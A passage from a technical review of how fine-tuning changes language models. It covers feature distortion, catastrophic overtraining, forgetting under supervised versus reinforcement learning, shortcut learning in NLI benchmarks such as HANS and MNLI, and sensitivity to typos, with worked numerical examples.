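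Head-only training did worst on every unfamiliar source, by almost 16 points on film reviews. This is the reverse of the image result. Head-first training scored about a point higher than full fine-tuning on two sources and slightly lower on the third, but these differences are no larger than the usual variation between runs.

Yet head-first training moved the features seven to ten times less than full fine-tuning did, on both familiar and unfamiliar text. Since preventing most of the movement hardly changed accuracy, the movement probably wasn't hurting this model much. This result covers one model on one task, sentiment, which depends less on sentence structure than NLI does. The MNLI results of Merchant and colleagues show that features move unevenly in language models too, but not that this makes the answers worse.

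Tomihari and Sato found a second reason why head-first training protects the features. Training the head alone makes its weights much larger (on RTE, their overall size grew from 0.78 to 31). With a large head, a small change in the features produces a large change in the scores. If a score is v times a feature, raising the score by 1 requires raising the feature by 1 when v = 1, but only by 0.1 when v = 10. They also rescaled heads before fine-tuning. Larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes, even when the heads were random, so size alone can protect the features.

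### Longer pre-training and fragile weights

A chat model usually has no new head and generates its answers through the same output layer it used in pre-training, so the cause Kumar and colleagues identified is largely absent. Fine-tuning can still damage such a model, and the amount of damage seems to depend on its pre-training.

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, a decoder with a billion weights, to follow instructions. The model's developers had published these copies from many points in its pre-training. Before fine-tuning, more pre-training always gave a better model. After fine-tuning, the copy that had seen 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one that had seen 2.3 trillion, by about 3% on a test of instruction following and 2% on science exam questions. It performed at the level of a copy pre-trained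 on only 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They didn't see it in a model with 7 billion weights pre-trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

To find the cause, they pre-trained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. Then they added random noise to the weights and measured the loss on web text again. The same amount of noise raised the loss more in models with longer pre-training. As pre-training got longer, the loss after adding noise fell while the benefit of the extra training outweighed this growing sensitivity, and then rose.

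Their mathematical model of this is a two-layer linear network that learns features one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength s reduces the loss by s². But noise of variance γ² in the weights then disturbs that feature too, which adds 2dγ²s to the loss, where d is the number of inputs. Learning the feature therefore lowers the total loss only if s is greater than 2dγ². With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, the threshold is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 2 removes 4 from the loss and adds 1, while learning a feature of strength 0.2 removes 0.04 and adds 0.1. Long pre-training eventually reaches features below the threshold, and the total loss starts to rise. More noise makes this happen earlier.

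The small models responded to fine-tuning much as they did to random noise. At a fixed learning rate, fine-tuning raised the loss on web text more after longer pre-training. Springer and colleagues then chose the best learning rate for each new task. Even so, pre-training the 30-million-weight model beyond some point worsened its loss on web text after fine-tuning on four of the tasks, including RTE. On RTE and TREC, it worsened the loss on the new task itself. A lower learning rate sometimes delayed the problem, but the model then learned the new task less well.

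*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) offers some independent support. It fine-tuned BERT models on GLUE tasks, starting from copies saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pre-training steps, and slightly disturbed the training along the way. More pre-training didn't consistently make the outcome more stable, and in decoders it sometimes made the outcome less stable.

### Learning rates and sharpness

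In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models with a billion weights each (Hubble, Gemma 3 and two generations of OLMo) at different learning rates, and compared the runs at the point where each had reached the same loss on the new data. Runs with higher learning rates had lost more general ability by then, and their features had rotated further from the pre-trained ones.

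Early in fine-tuning, doubling the size of an update roughly doubles how far it rotates the features but less than doubles how much it reduces the loss. A run with larger steps therefore rotates the features further for the same reduction in loss.

Rofin and colleagues trace overtraining to sharpness, or how steeply the loss curves upwards as the weights move away from their current values. Near a minimum, moving a distance δ in a direction with sharpness λ raises the loss by about ½λδ². A move of 0.1 raises it by 0.01 if λ is 2, and by 0.1 if λ is 20. Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training, which lets the network settle in sharper minima. If the loss is ½λw², a step with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηλ)w. When λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the network can't stay near the minimum. A smaller η raises that limit.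 Fine-tuning then starts from a sharper minimum, where the same movement raises the pre-training loss more.

On this account, the sensitivity comes more from the falling learning rate than from the number of tokens. The public OLMo-1B copies can't separate the two, because they differ in both. In the small models, however, Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in every run, and longer pre-training still increased the sensitivity. A longer run also spends more steps at low learning rates, which may give the network more time to reach sharp regions. That would reconcile the two accounts, but it's a guess. It's also unclear how well the 2/η limit describes large language models, because their training differs from plain gradient descent.

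The way fine-tuning begins matters too. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, went back to the OLMo-1B copies and replaced the abrupt change of task with a gradual one. The network minimised

(1 − α) × pre-training loss + α × new loss

with α rising steadily from 0 to 1. This reduced the damage linked to long pre-training, so the pre-trained weights alone don't determine how much a model loses. What the model saw earlier matters as well: in models with 135 million weights, *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that mixing data from a later training stage into pre-training made the skills from that stage more likely to survive further fine-tuning.

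### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

The fine-tuning discussed so far is supervised, meaning that the model learns to reproduce labels or answers it is given. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and the algorithm makes the successful ones more likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods by training dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5, with 3 billion weights, on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. They then tested these versions on six unrelated benchmarks. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning left the old abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reduced them substantially. Larger versions of Qwen, with up to 14 billion weights, also lost old abilities as they gained new ones through supervised fine-tuning.

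The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's output probabilities had moved on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one question it is the sum, over all possible answers, of

p₀ × ln(p₀ / p)

where p₀ is an answer's probability before fine-tuning and p its probability afterwards.

Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and a wrong one, C. The model starts by giving them probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Reinforcement learning that rewards A and B equally might raise both in proportion, ending at 0.84, 0.14 and 0.02. The KL divergence is then about 0.58. Supervised fine-tuning on data where the answer is always B might end at 0.01, 0.97 and 0.02. That model is also right 98% of the time, but its KL divergence is about 3.04 because training moved nearly all the probability away from A, which was already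 correct.

KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network that could be trained many times, and 71% in the language models. Measures of how far the weights or internal features had moved explained only 34% to 58% in the small network. This complicates the distortion account, since features can apparently move far without a matching loss of ability. Rofin and colleagues did find that rotation and forgetting were correlated, but they compared learning rates within supervised fine-tuning and measured angles instead of distances.

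Researchers disagree about why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. According to Shenfeld and colleagues, Lai and colleagues credited the negative examples. Reinforcement learning uses these to make wrong answers less likely, which ordinary supervised training doesn't do directly. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing four methods on the science questions. Training only on the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning. Training that used negative examples but took its answers from another source caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. These results suggest that reinforcement learning's advantage comes from training on the model's own answers.

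Supervised fine-tuning can limit forgetting just as well as reinforcement learning if it uses the right data. In the small image network, supervised training on correct labels chosen to move the output probabilities least caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

A drop on old benchmarks might only mean that the model now answers in the wrong format, so Shenfeld and colleagues also compared features on random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a scale where 1 means paragraphs keep the same neighbours in feature space, the model scored 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning had rearranged the features even for text unrelated to the task. The comparison doesn't show whether the old knowledge was gone or just harder to use, and the researchers don't yet have a mechanism linking KL divergence to forgetting.

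The advantage should be much smaller for a task like NLI. Reinforcement learning benefits from having many correct answers, some of them close to what the model would have written anyway. In NLI, each sentence pair has only one correct label. Every model that assigns it full probability has the same output probabilities for that pair, so none is closer to the original model's outputs than another.

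## How models learn shortcuts from the fine-tuning data

A fine-tuned model can keep most of its pre-trained features and still answer badly if its answers depend on the wrong ones. Fine-tuning strengthens whichever features predict the labels in the training set. In many datasets, these include shortcuts, which are surface cues that predict the labels almost as well as the reasoning the designers intended.

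### Why training favours a cue that is usually right

Suppose an NLI training set has 1,000 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, and 970 of them are entailments. A model that answers "entailment" whenever it detects this overlap is right on 97% of these pairs. Only the other 30 train it to use other information, such as who did what to whom.

We can calculate how strong that push is for a model that chooses between entailment and non-entailment, where p is the probability it gives to entailment. Each entailment pair pushes the entailment score up by 1 − p, and each non-entailment pair pushes it down by p. The total push on a feature's weight is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by the feature's value for that pair. The overlap feature is 1 for all 1,000 pairs. A structure feature, which follows the correct rule, is 1 for the entailment pairs and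 −1 for the rest.

| Stage of training | Push on overlap | Push on structure |
|---|---|---|
| Start, p = 0.5 for every pair | 485 − 15 = 470 | 485 + 15 = 500 |
| Later, p = 0.97 for every pair | 29.1 − 29.1 = 0 | 29.1 + 29.1 = 58.2 |

At the start, the pushes towards overlap and structure are nearly equal, so the outcome depends on which feature the network can compute more easily. If that is overlap, its weight grows first. By the time the model gives every pair a 97% probability of entailment, the push towards structure has fallen by 88%, and half of what remains comes from 30 pairs. With longer training, this remaining push might still lead the model to use structure.

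If the training data contain no counterexamples to a shortcut, they don't favour the correct rule over it. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) on pairs of numbers for which the answer always equalled both the first number plus 2 and the second number minus 2. They then tested the model on pairs for which the two rules give different answers, such as 17 and 5. It followed the first rule 65.3% of the time and the second 34.7%.

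Even an unreliable cue can have a large effect. Gao and colleagues also trained the model to choose among five diagnoses. Some training cases came with a suggested diagnosis that added no medical evidence but was right 70% of the time. The model later scored 65.8% on cases without a suggestion and 37.0% on the same cases with a wrong one. Part of this drop may have occurred because the model already tended to follow suggestions before this training.

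### Word overlap and HANS

The best-known shortcut in NLI is word overlap. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted the MNLI training pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in 2,158 of these pairs and does not in 261. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care", "I care"), so a model could handle them with a second shortcut, checking for negation. That leaves 128 of the 392,702 training pairs that clearly favour a model that attends to sentence structure.

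To find out what models had learned from these data, they built a test set called HANS. It has 30,000 pairs from 30 sentence templates and targets three shortcuts, each of which treats one kind of hypothesis as entailed:

- **Overlap:** any hypothesis that uses only the premise's words. This fails for "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors".
- **Subsequence:** any unbroken run of words from the premise. This fails for "The senator near the lawyer danced" and "The lawyer danced".
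- **Constituent:** any complete grammatical unit of the premise. This fails for "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" and "The actor slept".

Each shortcut gives the right answer for half of its pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so random guessing would score 50%. The table shows how four models trained on MNLI scored on the counterexamples. They all scored at least 93% on the pairs where the shortcut works.

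| Model | Design | MNLI | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | Matches words, ignores their order | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | LSTM, reads in both directions | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | Recurrent network that follows a syntax tree | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | Pre-trained transformer | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

ESIM reads words in order, but it did no better than DA, which has no access to word order. BERT did somewhat better on two of the shortcuts but got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object. Crowd workers scored 76% and linguists 97%. Unlike the models, the crowd workers were about as accurate on the counterexamples as on the other pairs.

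McCoy and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning erased BERT's knowledge of subjects and objects, because pre-trained BERT does well on verb agreement, which requires that knowledge. They think MNLI gave the model too little evidence that this knowledge matters for inference. Min and colleagues propose the same explanation, which they call the Missed Connection Hypothesis.

Adding 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to the training data raised BERT's accuracy to about 100% on every part of HANS. This alone doesn't show that BERT already had knowledge it wasn't using, since ESIM improved just as much without BERT's kind of pre-training.

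Tests on templates left out of the added data are more informative. In one of these tests, BERT got 84%, 93% and 98% on three unfamiliar kinds of counterexample, while ESIM got between 0% and 4%. One would expect this if BERT had learned grammar in pre-training and could apply it once the added data showed that it was relevant. The repair was incomplete, though, because BERT still scored 0% on passive sentences when the added data contained none.

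### Random seeds, model size and longer training

Chance can affect what a model learns when the evidence for a shortcut is weak or mixed. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of the same pre-trained BERT on MNLI. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the task head and the order of the training examples. They all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their scores on HANS overlap counterexamples ranged from 5% to 55%. On subject-object swaps, their scores ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, so the 0% in the original HANS study was at the bottom of the range.

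*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the fine-tuned copies relying on word overlap and those using syntax occupy separate basins in weight space, meaning regions of low loss with higher loss between them. Fine-tuning the same pre-trained weights can therefore produce either strategy, with almost the same accuracy on MNLI.

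Bigger models and longer training make the better strategy more likely. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) compared models after one and six passes through MNLI. The table gives median scores over six runs.

| Model | Passes | MNLI | Overlap pairs that are entailments | Overlap counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8% | 97.3% | 3.6% |
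| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9% | 99.4% | 9.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1% | 98.0% | 76.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8% | 99.8% | 81.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3% | 99.6% | 92.4% |

RoBERTa-base learned to tell the two kinds of pair apart, since its accuracy rose by 67 points on the counterexamples and barely fell on the entailments. The average of BERT-base's two overlap scores rose only from about 50% to 53%, so it had mostly just become less likely to answer "entailment". BERT may need still more training, as *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) notes that fine-tuning it for more than 10 passes significantly improves its HANS score.

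The results fit the calculation above, in which a few counterexamples keep influencing training after the model has learned the cue. Bandel and colleagues suggest that larger models respond better to rare examples because of their pre-training. Large versions of BERT and RoBERTa predicted the words of unusual sentences much better than the base versions, but were only slightly better on ordinary sentences. This is some evidence for their explanation, but it doesn't show that the same ability helps in fine-tuning. On a test of paraphrases with heavy word overlap, RoBERTa-large still got only 23.9% of the counterexamples right after six passes.

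Deleting the examples that support a shortcut isn't enough either. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (2025) removed MNLI entailments with high overlap and contradictions with a negated hypothesis. Ordinary training on the remaining examples gave accuracies of 54.3% on HANS and only 58.9% on MNLI itself. This may be because high overlap now appeared only in pairs that weren't entailments, which could have created the opposite shortcut.

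### Few-shot fine-tuning that starts with a prompt

A model can pick up the overlap shortcut from very few examples. In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) turned each NLI pair into a sentence with a gap between premise and hypothesis for RoBERTa-large to fill with "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". The model could answer in this format before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning kept the pre-trained output layer, so no new, randomly initialized task head could distort the features. Each fine-tuned version in the table was trained on 512 examples per label.

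| Procedure | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, no fine-tuning | 51.1% | 62.6% |
| Fine-tuning from the prompt | 84.3% | 54.8% |
| The same, with a penalty for moving the weights | 82.7% | 60.2% |
| Fine-tuning with a new task head | 81.4% | 52.6% |

Fine-tuning made the model much better at MNLI but worse at HANS. On HANS overlap pairs, its accuracy reached 100% on entailments and dropped below 10% on counterexamples.

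More passes through the same few examples didn't reverse the drop. The 512 examples per label make 1,536 in total, and a random sample of that size from MNLI contains on average only one overlap counterexample, so repeating the sample adds almost no evidence against the shortcut. The result therefore doesn't contradict Bandel and colleagues.

Utama and colleagues describe the drop as a form of catastrophic forgetting. The penalty recovered 5.4 of the 7.8 lost points by keeping the weights closer to their pre-trained values, which gives this explanation some support. However, the same recovery would occur if the knowledge was still in the network and the penalty only limited how much the answers came to depend on overlap. The original ability was also modest, at 12.6 points above chance.

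### Cues in the data and cues the model uses

Some cues are in the hypothesis alone. Crowd workers who had to write a false statement about a premise often just negated something, so words such as "not" and "never" became signs of contradiction. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in MNLI hypotheses, without the premises. It got 54.3% right, compared with 33.3% for guessing. On the three rounds of ANLI, whose writers were trying to fool a model, similar classifiers got only 42% to 43%.

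A cue in the data isn't necessarily one that a model relies on. In MNLI, the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested whether models use cues like this:

1. A language model proposed surface patterns, written as short programs that check for them.
2. Statistical tests kept the patterns that reliably went with one label.
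3. Another language model edited examples to remove a pattern without changing the right answer, and a further model checked the edits.
4. The researchers measured whether the classifier's probability for the associated label fell.

Nine of the ten patterns affected BERT, and six affected RoBERTa. The patterns linked to contradiction changed BERT's answers but not RoBERTa's, although both models were trained on MNLI. For sentiment, the method found no patterns that the models relied on.

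Fine-tuned models don't always rely strongly on shortcuts. The appendix to *Belief-Sim* (2026) reports tests on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models trained to predict how susceptible different groups of people are to misinformation. Removing shortcut features changed almost none of the predictions after head-only training, and at most about 11% after full fine-tuning, though these figures cover only the features that the researchers thought to remove.

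### Shuffled and repeated words

Researchers can also look for shortcuts without specifying them in advance, by destroying a sentence's meaning and checking whether the model's answer stays the same. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) tested nine such changes. For tasks with two texts, they changed only one. The table gives the percentage of a fine-tuned RoBERTa's answers that stayed the same under four of the changes.

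| Change | MNLI | QQP (duplicate questions) | SST-2 (film reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 79.4% | 88.4% | 84.8% |
| Words in alphabetical order | 79.1% | 88.3% | 83.3% |
| Least important half deleted | 69.4% | 80.4% | 82.5% |
| Least important half replaced by repeats of an important word | 49.7% | 77.1% | 81.3% |
| Expected from random answers | 33.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The model also stayed confident on the changed MNLI pairs, giving its chosen label an average probability of about 95%, compared with 98% for intact text. Two LSTM-based models were no more sensitive to the changes than RoBERTa. A RoBERTa model trained only on shuffled text reached about 97% of the usual accuracy on intact MNLI pairs, so a model can learn to predict most of MNLI's labels without word order.

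When Gupta and colleagues asked people to label the damaged NLI pairs as best they could, they got 35% right, compared with 77% for the originals. The 35% is an average over all nine changes, and people might do better on shuffled words alone. Readers can often still tell the sentiment of a shuffled review, since words like "dull" and "tedious" show what the reviewer thought in any order.

The model also had to choose one of the usual labels, so it couldn't reject an input. After training on damaged examples with an added "invalid" label, RoBERTa recognised 97% of the meaningless MNLI inputs, and its accuracy on intact pairs fell by only about two points. The model could therefore detect the damage, but ordinary fine-tuning hadn't trained it to do so.

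### Removing the nouns from MNLI and ANLI

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis extended this kind of test to current models in November 2026. They compared fine-tuned encoders with eight prompted large language models, using 19 ways of deleting or reordering words. Grok 4.7 reasoned before answering, and the other seven prompted models answered directly.

Damaged text can make a model favour one answer, which lowers its accuracy even if its scores still contain useful information. When the nouns were removed from MNLI pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer for 87% of them. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting each label's average score over all items from its score on each item. Suppose "neutral" averages 5 and "entailment" averages 3. An item that scores 5.2 for neutral and 4 for entailment is 0.2 above average for neutral and 1 above average for entailment, so the corrected answer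 is entailment. For DeepSeek, the correction raised retained performance (R) on MNLI from 22 to 49.

The table gives accuracy on intact text and R after all nouns are removed. The ANLI figures are averages over its three rounds. The scores needed for the correction were unavailable for Mistral and Grok, so their results use raw accuracy. The RoBERTa row uses a larger model for ANLI than for MNLI.

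| System | MNLI, intact | MNLI, R | ANLI, intact | ANLI, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8% | 72 | 56.1% | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63 | 75.2% | 29 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70 | 61.6% | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68 | 51.4% | 14 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47 | 55.6% | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56 | 71.4% | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49 | 57.7% | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36 | 63.6% | 23 |
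| Grok 4.7, reasons first | 71.8% | 43 | 77.9% | 38 |

Every system that answered directly retained more on MNLI (36 to 72) than on ANLI (14 to 29). Model size made little difference to retention. The larger OLMo model was 10 points more accurate than the smaller one on intact ANLI, but the two models had almost the same R values on MNLI.

Shortcuts may not explain the whole gap, because the two datasets also differ in content. When the researchers deleted numbers instead of nouns, the four open models retained 96 to 98 on MNLI but only 65 to 71 on ANLI. ANLI questions evidently depend more on specific facts such as dates and quantities. Deleting nouns may likewise remove more of what a competent reader needs in ANLI than in MNLI.

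Grok had almost the same R on both datasets, which could mean that reasoning before answering reduces reliance on shortcuts. But Grok was the only reasoning model tested, and only on the first 400 items of each task. The sampling error in its R on MNLI is therefore roughly 13 points either way, so the evidence that Grok is an exception is weak.

### Testing memorisation against shortcuts

MNLI has been public for years, so a model might stay accurate on damaged test pairs because it saw the originals in pre-training and recognises them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked for this contamination by asking a model to fill in missing words, measuring how predictable the rarest words in each item were, and searching OLMo's public pre-training data for exact 13-word matches.

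None of these measures supported memorisation as the explanation. The search found text from 72% of the premises in ANLI's first round but only 21% of MNLI's, although the models retained more on MNLI. Items whose premises appeared in the pre-training data did not consistently fare better than the rest either. Only seven of 80 comparisons showed statistically reliable differences, and those went in both directions. However, the search would miss paraphrased copies, and it covered the data for an earlier version of OLMo.

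To test for shortcuts, the study divided MNLI into easy items, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. When nouns were deleted, the larger OLMo model lost 7.5 points less on easy items than on hard ones. When only nouns and verbs were left, it lost more on the easy items. That edit deletes function words such as "no", which are among the strongest cues in MNLI hypotheses. The smaller OLMo model and Qwen showed the same reversal, but the other five models didn't show a consistent pattern on MNLI.

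The researchers therefore made new test items that no model could have memorised. They took sentences written for Wikipedia after 1 September 2026 and had two other language models write hypotheses for them, some following MNLI's instructions and examples and others avoiding the known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers checked the labels, which left 168 MNLI-style items and 148 cue-free ones. Another 52 pairs came from successive versions of Wikipedia articles, making 368 items in all.

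| Words left in the text | R, MNLI-style items | R, cue-free items |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except nouns | 50 to 75 | 37 to 57 |
| Only nouns and verbs | 42 to 59 | 62 to 74 |

With nouns removed, all eight models retained more on the MNLI-style items than on the others. With only nouns and verbs left, all seven models tested (Grok wasn't) retained less on the MNLI-style items. Memorisation can't explain this reversal, because the items were new. The reversal also makes it unlikely that MNLI-style items are simply more robust to any damage. But the second edit removes adjectives and adverbs as well as function words, so it doesn't isolate the effect of function words. On MNLI itself, restoring the adjectives and adverbs raised Qwen's R from 34 to 76.

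The new items have other weaknesses. Most had only one label from a volunteer, no volunteer was a native English speaker, and the cue-free hypotheses were longer. These problems affect the exact values more than the direction of the difference, which was the same for every model.

It's less clear where the prompted models learned the cues. RoBERTa could learn them from MNLI's training pairs, but the researchers didn't train the large models on the task. Their developers may have trained them on similar data. Negation may also be a sensible clue when much of a sentence is missing, since a hypothesis containing "never" often contradicts an affirmative premise.

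### When high retention is a bad sign

A high R after a paraphrase is a good sign, because a paraphrase keeps everything a reader needs. A high R after the nouns are deleted is suspicious, because if a model retains far more of its performance than a reader could, its answers must depend on something other than the meaning a reader would use.

A model that still answers correctly when part of its input is missing may be using a shortcut, but it can also be using knowledge. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested six models on yes-or-no biomedical questions from a benchmark called BioASQ, which normally come with passages of evidence. Without the evidence, the five models for which they give results retained 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance (measured by how well their scores separate "yes" from "no"). A classifier that used only the words of the questions did no better than always giving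 the more common answer, so the models were probably drawing on medical facts from pre-training. Some items can also still be answered by reading what remains after words are deleted. For example, deleting nouns doesn't change the MNLI contradiction between "You outwitted me" and "You have never outwitted me", because neither sentence contains any.

A model may use a shortcut whenever one is available and still be able to understand the text. All eight models scored between 93% and 98% on the intact cue-free items, so they could draw the right inference when the known cues were absent. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that understanding is sufficient but not necessary for a high score on MNLI.

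## How typos, synonyms and rewordings change a prediction

An edit can change a model's answer even when it preserves the text's meaning and every known shortcut cue. Tracing one misspelled word through a network shows how this happens.

### From a misspelled word to a different label

Suppose someone types "chesee" in the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy". A fine-tuned BERT handles the word in four steps:

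1. The tokenizer has no entry for "chesee", so it splits the word into pieces that are in its vocabulary, perhaps "che" and "see".
2. Each piece gets its own learned vector. In pre-training, these pieces mostly appeared inside other words, so neither vector holds what the network learned about cheese.
3. Attention mixes the vectors of all the tokens. This can repair some of the damage, because "eating" and "dairy" both suggest a food. Whatever it doesn't repair shifts C, the final vector that stands for the whole pair.
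4. The task head computes the label scores from the shifted C, and the label with the highest score becomes the answer.

A small numerical example illustrates the last step. Suppose C has only two features, and the task head's weights are (1, 0.5) for neutral and (0.5, 1) for entailment. Contradiction scores far lower, so we can ignore it. The table compares the original sentence with two versions that contain different typos.

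| Input | Features | Neutral | Entailment | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Typo A | (1.6, 1.8) | 2.5 | 2.6 | −0.1 |
| Typo B | (2.6, 1.6) | 3.4 | 2.9 | 0.5 |

The margin is the neutral score minus the entailment score. Both typos move the features by about the same distance, but only typo A changes the label. The change in the margin is

(w₁ − w₂) · Δ

where w₁ and w₂ are the two labels' weights and Δ is the shift in the features. The difference in weights is (0.5, −0.5) and typo A shifts the features by (−0.4, 0.8), so the margin changes by −0.2 − 0.4 = −0.6. That is more than the original margin of 0.5, so the label flips. Typo B raises both scores equally and has no effect. If the original margin had been 3, even typo A would have left it at 2.4 and the answer would have stayed the same.

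A confident model can still be fragile, though, because robustness depends on the size of the margin relative to the shift. Multiplying all the head's weights by 10 would raise the original margin to 5 and the model's confidence to over 99%, but typo A would then change the margin by −6 and still flip the label.

Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, found the pattern one would expect from this. They gave six prompted models (Qwen3 and Gemma 3, with 4 to 32 billion weights) 3,360 French questions from seven tasks. Each question came in three versions: original, lightly edited and more heavily edited. The edits removed apostrophes or accents, or replaced a letter with its neighbour on a French keyboard. For each model, the researchers then sorted the questions it had answered correctly in their original form into four equal groups by the difference in probability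 between its top two answers.

Most of the answers that turned wrong came from the group with the smallest differences. Under the heavier edits, this group accounted for 83% to 94% of these wrong answers in five of the models and 63% in the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B. So a small edit mostly changes answers that were already close to a tie.

In the same study, Yu and colleagues also made a version of each edited question with the edited words deleted. They then measured the difference in log probability between the correct answer and the most likely wrong one. On average, the heavier edits reduced this difference by only 20% to 27% as much as deleting the words did. The models could evidently still get most of the information they needed from a word with a wrong letter or a missing accent.

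On the questions where the edit turned a right answer wrong, the two smaller Gemma models would have done better on average if the edited words had been deleted. Those words may have pushed the models towards a wrong answer. But these questions were chosen because the edited version failed, which makes that version look worse than any alternative and explains some of the difference. The result is therefore only weak evidence that typos mislead models.

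### What typos do inside the network

Unfamiliar tokens can't be the whole explanation, because typos also disturb a network that reads one character at a time. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) pre-trained such a network, a small version of GPT-2 with 25 million weights, on simple children's stories that contained no typos. Each letter in a misspelled word was a familiar token, and only the order or combination of letters was new.

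To see what the network did with these words, they used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, much simpler network that learns to rebuild a layer's features from a small number of active components, which Suresh and colleagues call concepts. It computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Dz

where x is the original feature vector, z contains the strength of each concept, and x̂ is the rebuilt vector. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, so many concepts can be completely inactive. Training minimises

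‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the values in z)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many concepts. For the small GPT-2, x had 512 numbers and z had 4,096. Ordinary text should activate only a few of the numbers in z.

Suresh and colleagues put one typo in each of a growing share of the words and found that the number of different concepts that became active rose almost linearly with that share. When every word contained a typo, the network's sixth layer activated nearly 30% more concepts than for the clean text. They call these extra concepts spurious because they had no counterpart in the original story.

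They found a similar rise in Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights. Typos in 5% of the words in each question also lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, from 66.7% to 51.0%. Two OpenAI models, whose internal features the researchers couldn't inspect, lost accuracy too. GPT-4o mini fell from 82.1% to 74.9%. GPT-5-thinking-nano, which reasons before it answers, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, although most of its written reasoning suggested that it had detected the typos.

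This is good evidence that typos change the network's internal features, but weaker evidence that the extra concepts cause the wrong answers. Both increase with the number of typos, which could happen even if the errors had another cause, such as the loss of information from the original words. Memorisation may also contribute, since a typo could stop a model from recognising a question from its pre-training data. When the researchers repeated the test on a version of MMLU designed to avoid memorisation, the trends were similar but somewhat weaker.

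The concepts may be useful for choosing training data. Suresh and colleagues gave each text an "energy score", which adds the reconstruction error, divided by its typical value, to

the sum over all concepts of zᵢ × ln((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of training examples in which concept i is active. A concept that is active half the time adds nothing, since ln(1) = 0. One that is active 1% of the time has its strength multiplied by ln(99), or about 4.6. Rare concepts therefore raise the score most.

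The researchers fine-tuned the small GPT-2 on stories with typos, using groups of texts with different energy scores. They left the typos out of the loss so that the model would learn to read them without learning to produce them. When the scores came from the sixth layer, training on the highest-scoring texts gave a final loss just over 3% lower than training on the lowest-scoring ones, and it reached a comparable loss in two-thirds of the steps. The benefit is modest and depends on the layer. When the scores came from the middle layers, texts with intermediate scores worked best.

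### Why familiar words can also cause errors

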